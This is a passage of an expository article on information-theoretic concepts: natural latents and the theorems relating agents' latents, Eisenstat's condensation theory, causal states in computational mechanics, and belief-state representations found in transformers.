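- **Mediation:** Λ and all the private parts together are within ε bits of the shortest such description of all the strings.
- **Redundancy:** for each string taken alone, Λ and some private part are within ε′ bits of the shortest description of that string.

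If Λ meets the first condition and Λ′ meets the second, then K(Λ′ | Λ) is at most of the order of ε + ε′ + log K(x), where x stands for all the strings together. Information that several strings share must be in Λ, because repeating it in the private parts would waste space. Λ′ can contain only information that is in every string, because anything else would lengthen the description of some string that doesn't contain it. So a short program can compute Λ′ from Λ. If both agents' shared parts meet both conditions, each agent can compute the other's shared part from its own with a short program.

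This removes the million-bit gap for the channel. If Alice and Bob observe two matching strings, both find that string as the shared part, and if the strings are unrelated, the shared part is empty, regardless of what they believed about the channel beforehand.

The post uses the theorem to explain how a customer in a foreign bar can point at an unfamiliar drink, ask for "one of those", and get what they expected. This could fail if the customer classifies drinks by colour and the bartender by alcohol content. But if the drinks fall into groups, with a natural latent within each group and nothing in common between groups, there is only one way to form the groups, so the customer and the bartender will find the same ones. Drinks of different kinds do have some things in common, such as being liquids in glasses, so the post counts only what remains after the customer and the bartender have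 taken their shared background knowledge into account.

The main objection is that both agents must have seen exactly the same drinks, which the post calls its "most egregious simplification". But the proof needs only two strings over which both latents are natural, so a customer who has seen ten drinks and a bartender who has seen thousands could have just two in common. A more serious difficulty is that two people looking at the same glass from different sides don't receive the same string. The theorem requires agreement on data instead of agreement on predictions, and it doesn't allow for data that are only similar.

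Agents may use different computers, as long as the length of the program needed to simulate one on the other is counted in the errors. But no program can compute K in general, and the bound contains an unspecified constant, so the theorem gives no figures like the ones for the coin. One reader noted that the post doesn't prove that such latents exist, and suggested making some by choosing a complicated program as the shared part and running it on long random strings.

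### Latents with noise of their own

Even when two agents agree exactly on the observables, their latents can contain unrelated noise. A latent Λ is a **stochastic natural latent** to within ε if three quantities are at most ε: the mediation error I(X1; X2 | Λ), and the redundancy errors I(Λ; X2 | X1) and I(Λ; X1 | X2). It is a **deterministic natural latent** to within ε if the mediation error, H(Λ | X1) and H(Λ | X2) are all at most ε. The deterministic definition is stricter because X1 and X2 must each nearly determine Λ on their own. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* introduced this definition in July 2024 because it makes the proofs shorter and the bounds better.

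A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gave an everyday example. In a cold room, your mirror fogs up and you get goose pimples. Once you know the temperature, neither observation helps you predict the other. If you have already seen the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin. The temperature is then a stochastic natural latent, but not a deterministic one, because you still don't know its exact value. A deterministic replacement would be whether the temperature is low enough to fog the mirror. Another reader pointed out that this works only if fog and goose pimples begin at about the same temperature.

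If such a replacement always existed, anyone who found a stochastic natural latent would also have one that agents could translate exactly, or nearly so. Stochastic natural latents are easier to find in data, because a researcher can look for three variables, any two of which are independent given the third. In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered their other bounty for a proof that the replacement always exists, with errors only a few times as large.

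The proof announced in August 2025 has two main steps. The first replaces Λ with a new latent drawn from the distribution of Λ given X1. X2 gives no information about the new latent once X1 is known, so one redundancy error is exactly 0. The second step improves the new latent until no error can fall without another rising. Latent values compatible with the same observations then give the same predictions, so merging them loses nothing, and the merged latent is a function of the observables.

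Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen were studying the proof to tighten its bound when their numerical tests began to contradict it. The flaw was in the first step, which relied on an approximation that works only when two probabilities are nearly equal. In distributions with almost all their weight on one outcome, drawing the new latent can multiply the errors by an arbitrarily large factor. Lorell's substitute for this step measures errors by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, so it left the original conjecture open.

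Harwood and Gillen still thought the claim was true. They noted that some deterministic latents are always available. A constant has no redundancy error and a mediation error of I(X1; X2), while a copy of X1 has no mediation error and a redundancy error of H(X1 | X2). For two fair bits, the gap between the best stochastic and deterministic latents is widest when the bits match about 89% of the time. The constant and the copy then each have a total error of 0.5 bits. The best stochastic latent they found usually records the shared value when the bits match and tosses a fair coin when they don't. Its total error is about 0.275 bits, which gives their ratio of 1.82.

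Constants and copies alone cannot prove the conjecture. In the block example, each has an error of 1 bit, while the block label has none.

### The proof of August 2026

Lorell announced a new proof on 11 August 2026, after about a month of work with AI models. It is written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The theorem concerns totals. There is a constant C such that, for any X1 and X2 with finitely many values and any latent Λ, some function Γ of the observables satisfies

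I(X1; X2 | Γ) + H(Γ | X1) + H(Γ | X2) ≤ C × [I(X1; X2 | Λ) + I(Λ; X2 | X1) + I(Λ; X1 | X2)].

The same C works for every distribution, however many values the observables have. Another researcher, who had independently written a formal statement of the conjecture, confirmed that Lorell's proof establishes that version too.

The first proof gave C = 1,771. Readers working with AI models lowered it to 698 and then to 96, and one of them proved that no constant below about 1.95 works for every distribution. That lower bound is above the 1.82 that Harwood and Gillen found in small cases. There is also a Lean proof for any number of observables, with a constant that depends on that number.

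Γ is a function of the observables, so it is defined in both Alice's model and Bob's, even if Λ exists only in Alice's. If Λ has a total error of ε, the right-hand side is Cε, so every exact mediator in Bob's model determines Γ to within Cε bits. With C = 96, this bound is informative about a one-bit Γ only if ε is below about 0.01 bits. With C = 2, the limit would be half a bit.

Whether the theorem helps with the coin also depends on the size of C. When X1 and X2 are two runs of a thousand flips, the bias p is an exact mediator with a redundancy error of about half a bit for each run, so its total error is about 1 bit. The theorem guarantees a function of the flips with a total error of at most 96 bits, but a constant already does better, with an error of 3.9 bits. If C were near 2, the theorem would guarantee a total error of about 2 bits or less. Rounding p to the nearest tenth already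 achieves that, with a total error of about 1.6 bits.

Lorell hopes that a proof with a smaller constant will also be simpler and, ideally, show how to construct Γ. The current proof establishes that a suitable Γ exists, but it is very hard for a person to follow.

### Why the errors have to be added together

One researcher wanted a stronger theorem, in which Γ would have no more mediation error than Λ and at most a fixed multiple of Λ's redundancy error. A reader posted a counterexample produced by Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model.

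X1 is a fair bit, and X2 matches it 90% of the time. Λ records X1 with probability 1% and is otherwise blank, whatever the bits are. The table compares it with two deterministic latents:

| Latent | Mediation error | Sum of redundancy errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 recorded 1% of the time | 0.526 | 0.005 | 0.530 |
| Constant | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Copy of X1 | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 |

The constant has slightly too much mediation error, so the stronger theorem would exclude it. Every other function of the two bits has redundancy errors totalling at least 0.469 bits. If the four possible pairs are arranged in a ring so that neighbours have either the same X1 or the same X2, a function that is not constant must change value at least twice around the ring, and each change adds 0.2345 bits. The best permitted Γ therefore has 100 times the redundancy error of Λ. If Λ recorded X1 one time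 in a million, the factor would be a million, so no fixed multiple of Λ's error is enough.

Λ can use private randomness to mix two deterministic latents in any proportion, but a function of the observables has to be one or the other. Lorell's theorem allows Γ to have slightly more mediation error in return for much less redundancy error. The constant latent is then acceptable, since its total error is almost the same as Λ's. Allowing even a small fixed amount of extra mediation error would keep the factors in this family of examples bounded. The researcher who proposed the stronger theorem accepted the counterexample and is now working on a weaker version.

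## Agents with many latents, each explaining part of the data

So far, Alice and Bob have each used one latent, or a few treated as one, to account for everything they observe. Someone who knows about cats, elections and the weather has many concepts and uses different ones for different observations. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a single latent is guaranteed to translate between agents under certain conditions, but their theorem doesn't show how an agent should divide a large model into latents. In *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025), Sam Eisenstat proposes a standard for this and proves that if any two agents meet it, their latents will correspond.

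### Tying each latent to some of the observables

In Eisenstat's theory, a model of observables X1 to Xn has one latent Λ_A for each non-empty set A of observables, and Λ_A *contributes* to exactly the observables in A. Most of these latents are usually constants, which we can ignore. The latents that contribute to an observable must together determine it, so an observable's private noise also counts as a latent, contributing only to that observable. Λ_A is *above* Λ_B if A contains all of B and at least one more observable.

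Suppose four points lie on a line with positions 0 to 7. Points 1 and 2 form one cluster, and points 3 and 4 form another. A series of fair coin tosses fixes the positions:

- One toss chooses the lower half of the line (0 to 3) or the upper half (4 to 7) for all four points.
- Each cluster has a toss that chooses the lower or upper pair of positions within that half.
- Each point has a toss of its own that chooses one of the two positions in its cluster's pair.

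If the tosses choose the lower half and then the upper pair for the first cluster, points 1 and 2 must each be at position 2 or 3. Alice's latents are the results of the seven tosses, each with an entropy of 1 bit. The half contributes to all four points, and each cluster's pair contributes to the two points in that cluster.

These points have no natural latent. The half is the only informative fact that every point reveals on its own, so it is the largest redund. But it is not a mediator, because two points in the same cluster still share 1 bit of information given the half.

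### Scoring a model

*Condensation* (Demski 2025) explains Eisenstat's standard by imagining a clerk at an information desk. The clerk's reference notebooks have tags listing the questions they help to answer. Visitors may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The less text the clerk has to fetch in total, the better the set of notebooks. A notebook on differential equations, tagged for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, saves text when a visitor asks about both, because neither of the specialised notebooks has to repeat the material. The questions stand for observables, the notebooks for latents, and the tags on a notebook for the set A.

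Let B be the set of observables in a question, and let H(X_B) be their joint entropy. Eisenstat defines two costs:

- The **simple score** of B is the sum of H(Λ_A) over every A that overlaps B.
- The **conditioned score** of B is the sum of H(Λ_A | all latents above Λ_A) over every A that overlaps B.

For each latent Λ_A, the conditioned score counts only the information that the latents above Λ_A don't already provide. It can do this because any question that involves Λ_A also involves every latent above it. The conditioned score is never higher than the simple score. It is also never lower than H(X_B), because the latents involved determine X_B.

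For the four points, the table compares the conditioned score of Alice's hierarchy, in bits, with those of two less structured models. One puts all the positions into a single latent that contributes to everything. The other has no shared latents and stores each position separately.

| Question | Joint entropy | One latent for everything | Each point separately | Alice's hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
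| One point | 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Two points in the same cluster | 4 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Two points in different clusters | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Three points | 6 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| All four points | 7 | 7 | 12 | 7 |

The single latent is efficient only for questions about all the points, since it includes information irrelevant to any smaller question. The separate latents are efficient only for questions about one point at a time, since the latents for two points in the same cluster repeat both the half and the pair.

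Both scores for Alice's hierarchy equal the joint entropy in every row. Eisenstat calls it a **perfect condensation** when the conditioned score equals the joint entropy for every set of observables, and *simply perfect* when the simple score does too. Alice's hierarchy is simply perfect, but it would not be if each cluster's latent recorded the available positions, such as "4 or 5". That latent would have 2 bits of entropy and would repeat the information about which half the positions are in. The simple score for one point would rise to 4 bits, but the conditioned score would stay at 3.

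The score also penalises a correct latent that contributes to the wrong observables. In an example from Kirchner's *Elementary condensation* (2026), a fair coin sets the topic to animals or tools, and each of three words is then chosen from two options for that topic. If the topic latent contributes only to the second and third words, the first word's own latent must also encode the topic. Answering a question about the first two words then requires latents with a total entropy of 4 bits, although the words' joint entropy is 3 bits.

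### What two perfect condensations share

The gap between the conditioned score of B and H(X_B) is the sum of two quantities, neither of which can be negative:

- the uncertainty about the latents involved that remains for someone who knows X_B;
- the dependence between those latents that the latents above them do not explain.

A condensation is perfect when both are zero for every B. Eisenstat's Theorem 5.10 restates this as two conditions. First, every latent must be a function of each single observable it contributes to. Second, each latent, given those above it, must be independent of all the others except those below it. Alice's model meets both conditions, because any one point reveals its half and its cluster's pair, and all the tosses are independent.

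These conditions are closely related to redundancy and mediation, and they lead to a similar agreement theorem. According to Theorem 5.15, if Alice and Bob both have perfect condensations of the same observables, then for any set A, Alice's Λ_A *together with all the latents above it* is isomorphic to the corresponding collection of latents in Bob's model.

The argument for points 1 and 2 uses the earlier proof that a mediator determines a redund. Let R be all of Alice's latents that contribute to both points. Each point alone determines R. In Bob's model, the group of latents that contribute to each point determines that point's position. The two groups are independent given the latents they share. Bob's shared latents are therefore a mediator between the groups, and R is a redund, so these latents determine R. The same argument works with Alice and Bob exchanged. For a larger set, we can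 add one observable at a time.

The theorem does not match individual latents between models. Suppose Bob's latent for a cluster records whether its pair is an inner one (2 and 3, or 4 and 5) or an outer one (0 and 1, or 6 and 7). His model also scores perfectly. But "inner" means the upper pair in the lower half and the lower pair in the upper half. Since the halves are equally likely, "inner" alone gives no information about whether the pair is upper or lower. Bob's latent for the cluster and Alice's therefore have zero mutual information, yet either can be converted into the other given the half. Translating between the two models would have to start at the top and use the latents above each one to translate it.

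### When the condensations are imperfect

Theorem 6.8, which Eisenstat calls the objectivity theorem, covers models with errors. Let R be any bundle of Alice's latents, and choose two sets of observables, S and T. Let U be Bob's latents that contribute to something in S, let V be those that contribute to something in T, and let W be the latents in both U and V. Then

H(R | W) ≤ H(R | X_S) + H(R | X_T) + I(U; V | W).

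This is the earlier inequality for approximate natural latents, with W as the mediator. The full theorem allows more than two sets. Each extra set narrows down Bob's latents further and adds two errors, one for recovering R from the new set and one for dependence between Bob's latents.

Larger sets S and T usually make R easier to recover, but they also let more of Bob's latents into W. If S is point 1 and T is point 3, W contains only Bob's version of the half. If S is points 1 and 3 and T is points 2 and 4, W also contains both of his cluster latents. When information that Alice keeps in one latent has spread into neighbouring latents in Bob's model, a larger W can still capture it, but the correspondence is less specific.

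Translation in this direction requires that Alice's latents be recoverable from the observables and that Bob's nearly satisfy the right independence conditions. Neither agent's model contains both R and W, so Eisenstat combines the two into a joint model. The bound holds for any joint model that agrees with each agent's own probabilities.

### Thirty-six points in four clusters

Jeremy Gillen and Daniel Chiang worked through a larger example in March 2026. Their observables are 36 points in a plane, arranged in four clusters. The clusters form two groups, with the cluster centres in each group fairly close together. All four clusters have the same shape, which is either round or stretched along one of two diagonals.

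They scored three ways of modelling the points. A sequence model generates the points one by one, each depending on all the earlier ones, so the new randomness at each step affects that point and every later one. A question about the first point involves only the first step's randomness, but a question about the last point involves as much as one about all 36. Another common approach uses a neural network to turn one random vector into the whole picture. Every part of the vector may affect every point, so the score is good only for the question about all of them.

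The third model has a latent for the common shape, one for the centre of each group, one for the centre of each cluster, and separate noise for each point. Its scores are much closer to the joint entropy for most sets of points. They don't match it exactly because a few points don't completely determine the shape and the centres. One point gives a fairly good estimate of its cluster's centre, but hardly shows which way the cluster is stretched. Gillen and Chiang conclude that condensation works well when one or a few observations are enough to estimate the relevant latents precisely.

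Here, the description a person would probably give after watching several such pictures scores best. But Gillen and Chiang compared only a few models they had chosen themselves. Eisenstat's theory gives a way to compare models but no procedure for finding the best one.

### How condensation extends natural latents

Gillen and Chiang also proved that natural latents are a special case of condensation. Suppose Λ is a natural latent with mediation error at most ε, and each observable determines Λ to within ε bits. We can build a condensation by making Λ contribute to every observable and storing each observable in its own latent. The conditioned score of every set is then within 2ε of the joint entropy.

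Conversely, suppose every conditioned score is within ε of the joint entropy. Then the latents that contribute to more than one observable together form a mediator to within ε. All the observables but any one determine these latents to within ε, though a single observable may not. This is the weaker form of redundancy in Wentworth and Lorell's first write-up. In the four-point example, these latents are the half and both pairs. Any three points determine all of them, but a single point determines only the half and one of the pairs.

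A condensation can also contain many natural latents in the usual sense, each for a different set of observables. The latents that contribute to *all* members of a set form an approximate natural latent for that set if the members share almost nothing else. The half and the first pair together form a natural latent for points 1 and 2, while the half alone is natural for points 1 and 3. The half is not a natural latent for all four points, because points in the same cluster share additional structure that it doesn't capture.

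So condensation gives a precise meaning to the suggestion that everyday concepts are structures built from several natural latents. If the only shared latent contributes to everything, Eisenstat's theorem reduces to the result that two natural latents are isomorphic. If there are more levels, the theorem's guarantee applies to each latent in context, as with Bob's inner and outer pairs.

### Almost perfect condensation

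Perfect condensation requires each observable on its own to determine every latent that contributes to it. A single coin flip is far from determining the coin's bias. Suppose Alice again allows only the eleven biases from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, all equally likely, and the observables are single flips. If the bias contributes to every flip, a question about one flip has a conditioned score of 3.46 bits for the bias plus 0.64 bits for the flip given the bias, although the flip's entropy is only 1 bit. Storing each flip separately takes fewer bits for questions about nine or fewer flips, and using the bias takes fewer for questions about ten or more.

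Demski's *Condensation and relevance* (2026) uses the coin as an example of condensation finding the right latent, the bias. This holds for questions about many flips, but the scores for questions about only a few flips count against having the bias as a latent.

In 2026, Eisenstat introduced **almost perfect condensation** to handle cases like this. It limits the number of latents and replaces the other requirements with approximate ones. For some threshold m, any set containing more than m of the observables to which Λ_A contributes must nearly determine Λ_A and everything above it. Alice's coin meets this condition if she flips it a million times and m is 1,000, since a thousand flips nearly determine which of the eleven biases is correct. The latents must also be approximately independent in the way perfect condensation requires. A low conditioned score for every question implies both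 approximate conditions, but the coin meets both without having a low score for every question.

Eisenstat's example uses many dice with unknown, independent biases. Each observation is the sum of one roll from each of two dice, and each die contributes to many observations, paired with different dice. A single sum gives little information about either die, but the full set of sums can reveal all the biases.

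How closely two agents' latents match depends on whether the latents are *well separated*. A model's latents are well separated if, for any two that contribute to more than one observable, at least one contributes to more than m observables that the other does not. If Alice's and Bob's models are both well separated, their latents should match one to one, and matching latents should nearly determine each other. If only Alice's model is, each of her latents should correspond to a group of Bob's. If neither is, each agent can still work out any one of its latents from a small number of the other's. Eisenstat describes these results without full statements or proofs, and wants less artificial examples than the dice.

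A random walk shows why we can't always expect a one-to-one match between two agents' latents. A walker takes 1,024 steps along a line, each to the left or right with equal probability, and the observables are the positions after each step. Alice divides the walk at step 512, then divides each half in the middle, and so on. Her latents are copies of the positions at these cuts. Given the position at a cut, the earlier and later parts of the walk are independent, so her model has the required independence. Bob's model also has it if he makes his first cut at step 410 instead.

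None of Alice's latents near the top of her hierarchy determines Bob's latent, the position at step 410, but a few of them together nearly do. Given the starting point and the position at step 512, the standard deviation of Bob's latent is about 9 steps. Adding Alice's cut at step 384 reduces it to about 4.5, and also adding her cut at step 416 reduces it to 2.2. The match is *few to one*, meaning that each of Bob's latents depends mainly on a few of Alice's, and vice versa. This is much weaker than a shared vocabulary, but it still rules out most pairs of models in which the agents' latents are unrelated.

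The random walk has structure at every scale, and Eisenstat expects similar difficulties with pictures. One latent might describe the rough shape of a tree and another a large branch. The theory can separate the two only if the tree's shape can be recovered from observations that miss the branch. This works if the branch is tiny compared with the tree, but if they are similar in size, missing the branch may leave the tree's shape uncertain. The same problem arises in the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism, near its critical temperature, where patches of aligned atoms contain smaller patches of every size. Physicists summarise these patches in several ways, and Eisenstat would like a theorem about how their summaries correspond.

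### When no good condensation exists

With only two observables, a perfect condensation exists if and only if an exact natural latent does. A little noise therefore rules out a perfect condensation, just as it destroys the common part.

Three observables may have no perfect condensation. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits, and let X3 be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Any two of the three are independent, but any two determine the third. In a perfect condensation, a latent that contributed to two or more of them would be a function of each one alone, so it would be constant because they are independent. That would leave only a separate latent for each bit, for a total of 3 bits, but the joint entropy is 2 bits.

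Demski traces such failures to negative *interaction information*. Here X1 and X2 have no mutual information, but they share 1 bit given X3. He notes that even an approximately perfect condensation is sometimes impossible.

The example also shows how agreement fails. Alice uses X1 and X2 as latents and calculates X3 from them, so X1 contributes to the first and third observables and X2 to the second and third. Her score equals the joint entropy for every question except one about X3 alone, where it is 2 bits instead of 1. Bob uses X1 and X3 and calculates X2, so his score is too high only for a question about X2 alone. Each agent makes a single one-bit error, and nothing in the data favours either choice. Yet Bob's latent X1 contributes to both the first and second observables, while Alice has no latent that does. For that pair, Bob's bundle contains 1 bit and Alice's is empty.

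### How much depends on the rules

The score does not account for computation. Two latents with equal entropy are scored the same even if one takes a second to use and the other takes a thousand years, so two agents with different computing abilities may have good reasons to choose different latents. Demski regards this as a serious limitation of condensation as a model of thought.

He also thinks the rule about which latents an agent must read is artificial. Eisenstat's results depend on questions that cover several observables, and on the requirement to read every latent that contributes to any of them. A commenter on Demski's review objected that one latent per question is always "perfect". This is right if each question concerns a single observable, as the first row of the table shows. Questions about several observables give an agent a reason to store the shared information once.

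Demski would prefer to let the agent decide what to read, but then the problem becomes trivial, because an agent that minimized only reading could store a separate compressed answer for every possible combination of observables and read only the one it needed. Penalizing storage as well would discourage this. An agent that minimized only storage would instead compress everything together. Demski suggests that a theory of concepts might lie somewhere between these two extremes, but the agreement theorem would need a new proof for such a theory.

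Condensation has a further difficulty when it measures strings instead of probabilities. In the example from *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting*, the observables are random bits, 70% of which are 1s. Each has an entropy of 0.88 bits, but recording it takes a string of at least one whole bit, so a shared string recording the 70% would save nothing. An agent could compress the bits in small groups, but it would then need a longer string to answer a question about a single bit. Demski proposes allowing symbols whose lengths are fractions of a bit. Another proposal is to score the lower latents using a probability distribution supplied by the top latent.

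Agents must also start with the same observables. Demski points out that these can be any variables that both agents already believe in, not just sensor readings. The theorem can therefore extend agreement on simpler concepts to more abstract ones, but it cannot establish the initial agreement on observables.

Kirchner's tests on small language models show how much the list of observables matters. Kirchner took the words in a short passage as the observables and extracted possible latents from a network's internal activity. One method was a sparse autoencoder, which looks for features that are rarely active, and another was principal component analysis, which looks for the directions in which the activity varies most. Each latent contributed to the word positions with which it had mutual information. On artificial data with seven planted yes-or-no facts, the sparse autoencoder achieved 86%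 of the best possible improvement in score. It also did best on the openings of children's stories, with a feature that detected "once upon a time there was a". On random passages from the web, however, no method improved the score by more than about 0.1 bits. Kirchner explains that such passages may share many concepts but none tied to fixed positions, and suggests phrases or clauses as better observables.

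Principal component analysis did better than the autoencoder when the shared fact was which of 50 words had appeared first. Each method could supply only four yes-or-no latents. The autoencoder's latents detected four particular words, while those from principal component analysis divided the whole list into broad groups, which conveyed more information. Kirchner did not test whether two models with good scores contain the same latents, but proposed doing so by training two autoencoders from different random starts.

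## What every optimal predictor of a sequence must remember

So far, Alice and Bob could use any latent that explained the observables, even one they could work out only after seeing all of them. An agent that forecasts a sequence as it arrives has less freedom, because it can carry forward only what it has learned from the past. Under this restriction, agents that predict alike must share something even when no natural latent exists.

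### Causal states

Let X1 be the past (everything the agents have observed so far) and let X2 be the future. Two pasts belong to the same **causal state** if every possible future has the same probability after either one. James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced causal states in 1989, according to *Generative sequence modeling for infinite memory processes via predictive states* (2026). Despite the name, a causal state depends only on probabilities and need not physically cause anything.

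In the coin and urn example, if the first n results contain k heads, Alice's and Bob's forecasts depend only on n and k, so each pair of values is a causal state. Bob's urn then holds k + 1 black balls and n − k + 1 white ones, so its contents correspond one-to-one with the causal states. Alice's belief about the bias p is a curve proportional to p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), which also determines n and k. Her *belief* about p is therefore isomorphic to his urn, although the latent p itself and the urn are not functions of each other.

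### Why an optimal memory determines the causal state

Suppose an agent keeps a memory M, which is some function of the past, and forgets everything else. The memory is optimal if the agent can forecast as well from M as from the entire past. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, write this as a condition on entropy:

H(next L observations | M) = H(next L observations | X1) for every L.

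Every optimal memory determines the causal state. Suppose one value of a memory M covers two equally likely pasts, and that heads has a probability of 0.9 after one of them and 0.1 after the other. An agent that remembers which past occurred has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the next result. An agent that remembers only M has to average the two forecasts, which gives heads a probability of 0.5 and leaves one bit of uncertainty. Uncertainty increases whenever a value of M covers pasts with different forecasts, because the entropy of an average of different distributions is always greater than the average of their entropies. An optimal memory therefore never combines pasts from different causal states, except perhaps some with a total probability of 0, so anyone who knows M can work out the causal state.

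The causal state, S, is an optimal memory, because all the pasts in it lead to the same forecasts. It is also the smallest, because S is a function of every optimal memory M, so H(S) ≤ H(M). If the two entropies are equal and finite, then H(M | S) = H(M) − H(S) = 0, so M is also a function of S. The smallest optimal memory is therefore unique up to relabelling. Shalizi and Crutchfield call H(S) the *statistical complexity* of the process.

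S is the smallest mediator between past and future that is a function of the past. In the noisy-copy example, which lacked that last condition, no informative fact had to be in both agents' latents, because Alice's could be X1 and Bob's X2. But if X1 comes first, Bob cannot remember X2 before it happens. The two values of X1 lead to different forecasts, so both agents must remember which one occurred.

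The theorem requires optimal forecasts of futures of every length. If two pasts give the same forecasts for the next ten observations but different ones after that, an agent that needs to predict only those ten can ignore the difference. But suppose an agent must make the best forecast of the next observation at every step, and updates its memory using only the old memory and the latest observation. It could compute the probability of any future sequence from its present memory by multiplying successive one-step forecasts, so that memory must contain everything in the past that is relevant to the whole future.

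### The even process

Travers and Crutchfield (2011), in *Equivalence of History and Generator ε-Machines*, illustrate causal states with the even process, a random sequence of 0s and 1s in which the number of 1s between two 0s is always even. A **hidden Markov model** can generate it. Such a model has a hidden state that changes at random from step to step, and it outputs a symbol at each step. Alice's model has two states:

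- From state A, it outputs 0 and stays in A, or outputs 1 and moves to B, each with probability 1/2.
- From state B, it always outputs 1 and returns to A.

An agent that has seen at least one 0 can find the state by counting the 1s since the last 0. If the count is even, the model is in A, and the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the count is odd, the model is in B, and the next symbol is always 1. The process therefore has two causal states. It spends two thirds of its time in A, so its statistical complexity is 0.918 bits. Remembering a fixed number of recent symbols would not be enough, because they might all be 1s, and the agent would not know whether the full run of 1s had even or odd length.

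Bob's model has three states, because he splits A into A1 and A2. A1 and A2 each output 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a 1 leads to B. After a 0 from A1, the model stays in A1. After a 0 from A2, it stays in A2 or moves to A1 with equal probability. B always outputs 1, and the model then moves to A1 or A2 with equal probability.

Bob's **belief state** is his probability distribution over the hidden states, given the past. When he sees a symbol, his new probability for a state j is proportional to a sum over all states i. Each term is his old probability for i times the chance that the model outputs that symbol and moves from i to j. His beliefs map onto the causal states as follows:

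| Past ends in | Belief in A1 | Belief in A2 | Belief in B | Causal state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 011 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | even |
| 0110 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | even |
| 01100 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0 | even |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | odd |

Each further 0 halves Bob's probability for A2, so he has infinitely many possible beliefs. But his total probability for A1 and A2 is always either 1 or 0, and this total is the causal state. Alice's memory does not contain the rest of Bob's belief, which is not needed for prediction.

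In this process, the causal state is also a natural latent between past and future. The future determines it too, since the number of 1s before the next 0 is even if the process is in state A and odd if it is in state B. Every mediator between past and future therefore determines the causal state, including the hidden state of any hidden Markov model that generates the process.

### How many hidden models fit one process

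Two hidden Markov models are equivalent if they give the same probability to every finite sequence, as Alice's and Bob's do. Travers and Crutchfield point out that if any hidden Markov model generates a process, infinitely many do, and they are not just relabellings of one another. In the late 1950s, David Blackwell and Lambert Koopmans raised the problem of identifying such models from their output. According to *Reductions of Hidden Information Sources*, it remained unsolved for almost 40 years. Ito, Amari and Kobayashi published a general test for equivalence in 1992.

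Agents can check whether they agree on observables by comparing only sequences up to a certain length. *Identifiability of finite-state ε-machines from finite summaries* (2026) cites Azaria Paz's result that if models with r and s states are not equivalent, their predictions differ for some sequence of at most r + s − 1 symbols. Alice's model has two states and Bob's has three, so if their predictions agree for every sequence of up to four symbols, they agree for all sequences.

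Travers and Crutchfield prove that a finite model in which every state can lead to every other is unique up to relabelling if it meets two conditions. First, the current state and the output must together determine the next state, a property called *unifilarity*. Second, any two states must give different probabilities to some future. The states of this unique model are the causal states. Bob's model breaks both conditions, because a 0 from A2 can lead to two states, and A1 and A2 give the same probabilities to all futures.

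### Two hidden states, infinitely many causal states

A model that is not unifilar can be much smaller than the memory needed to predict its output. The standard example is the *simple nonunifilar source*, which also has two states, A and B. From A, it always outputs 1 and either stays in A or moves to B, with equal probability. From B, it either outputs 1 and stays in B or outputs 0 and returns to A, with equal probability.

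A 0 shows that the source is now in A. Suppose n 1s follow. The source may have stayed in A throughout, which has probability 1/2^n. Or it may have moved to B at any one of the n steps and stayed there, and each of these possibilities also has probability 1/2^n. The odds on B are therefore n to 1, so an observer should give B a probability of n/(n + 1) and the next 0 a probability of half that:

| 1s since the last 0 | Probability of B | Probability that the next symbol is 0 |
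|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/8 |

Each count gives a different forecast, so the process has infinitely many causal states. An optimal predictor has to remember the exact count, however long the run of 1s. The count has an entropy of about 2.71 bits, compared with 1 bit for the source's own hidden state. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) also reports the 2.71-bit figure.

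This does not contradict the theorem, because the hidden state is not a function of the past. No observer can use it as a memory, so observers have to use their beliefs about it instead. The hidden state still mediates between past and future, but it does not determine the count, and the future does not reveal the count either. Two optimal predictors of this process must therefore both remember the count, although the latent that one of them uses to explain the process may not determine it.

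The required memory is also large, given that the past provides only about 0.147 bits of information about the future. An agent that distinguishes only counts of 0, 1, 2 and "3 or more" needs four memory states and loses less than a thousandth of a bit per forecast. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on optimality, because agents whose forecasts are very good but not optimal can leave out most of the distinctions.

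### Looking for belief states in transformers

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in most large language models. It reads a sequence of symbols, or *tokens*, and gives probabilities for the next one. At each position it has a long list of numbers, the *residual stream*, and each layer adds to it.

The theorem does not apply directly to transformers. A recurrent network has to pass a memory from one step to the next, but a transformer can access all earlier tokens at every step, so it need not store a summary of them. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) proposes also training transformers to predict their own next internal state, so that they form such a summary.

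Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether ordinary training is enough. They trained a small transformer on the output of Mess3, a hidden Markov model with three states and three tokens. A belief about the three states is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The optimal beliefs for Mess3 form a fractal pattern in this triangle. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) notes that the process has uncountably many causal states.

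Shai and colleagues calculated the optimal belief for every input and used linear regression to predict it from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream. The fractal appeared in the predicted beliefs, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. A second regression, fitted to 20% of the inputs, did nearly as well on the other 80%. The fit was poor early in training. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so it was not imposing the fractal on arbitrary data.

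One weakness of Mess3 as a test is that the belief is a linear function of the next-token probabilities, so a network that stored only those probabilities would pass. Another test therefore used a process that repeatedly outputs two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer who does not know where each group of three begins can have 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit.

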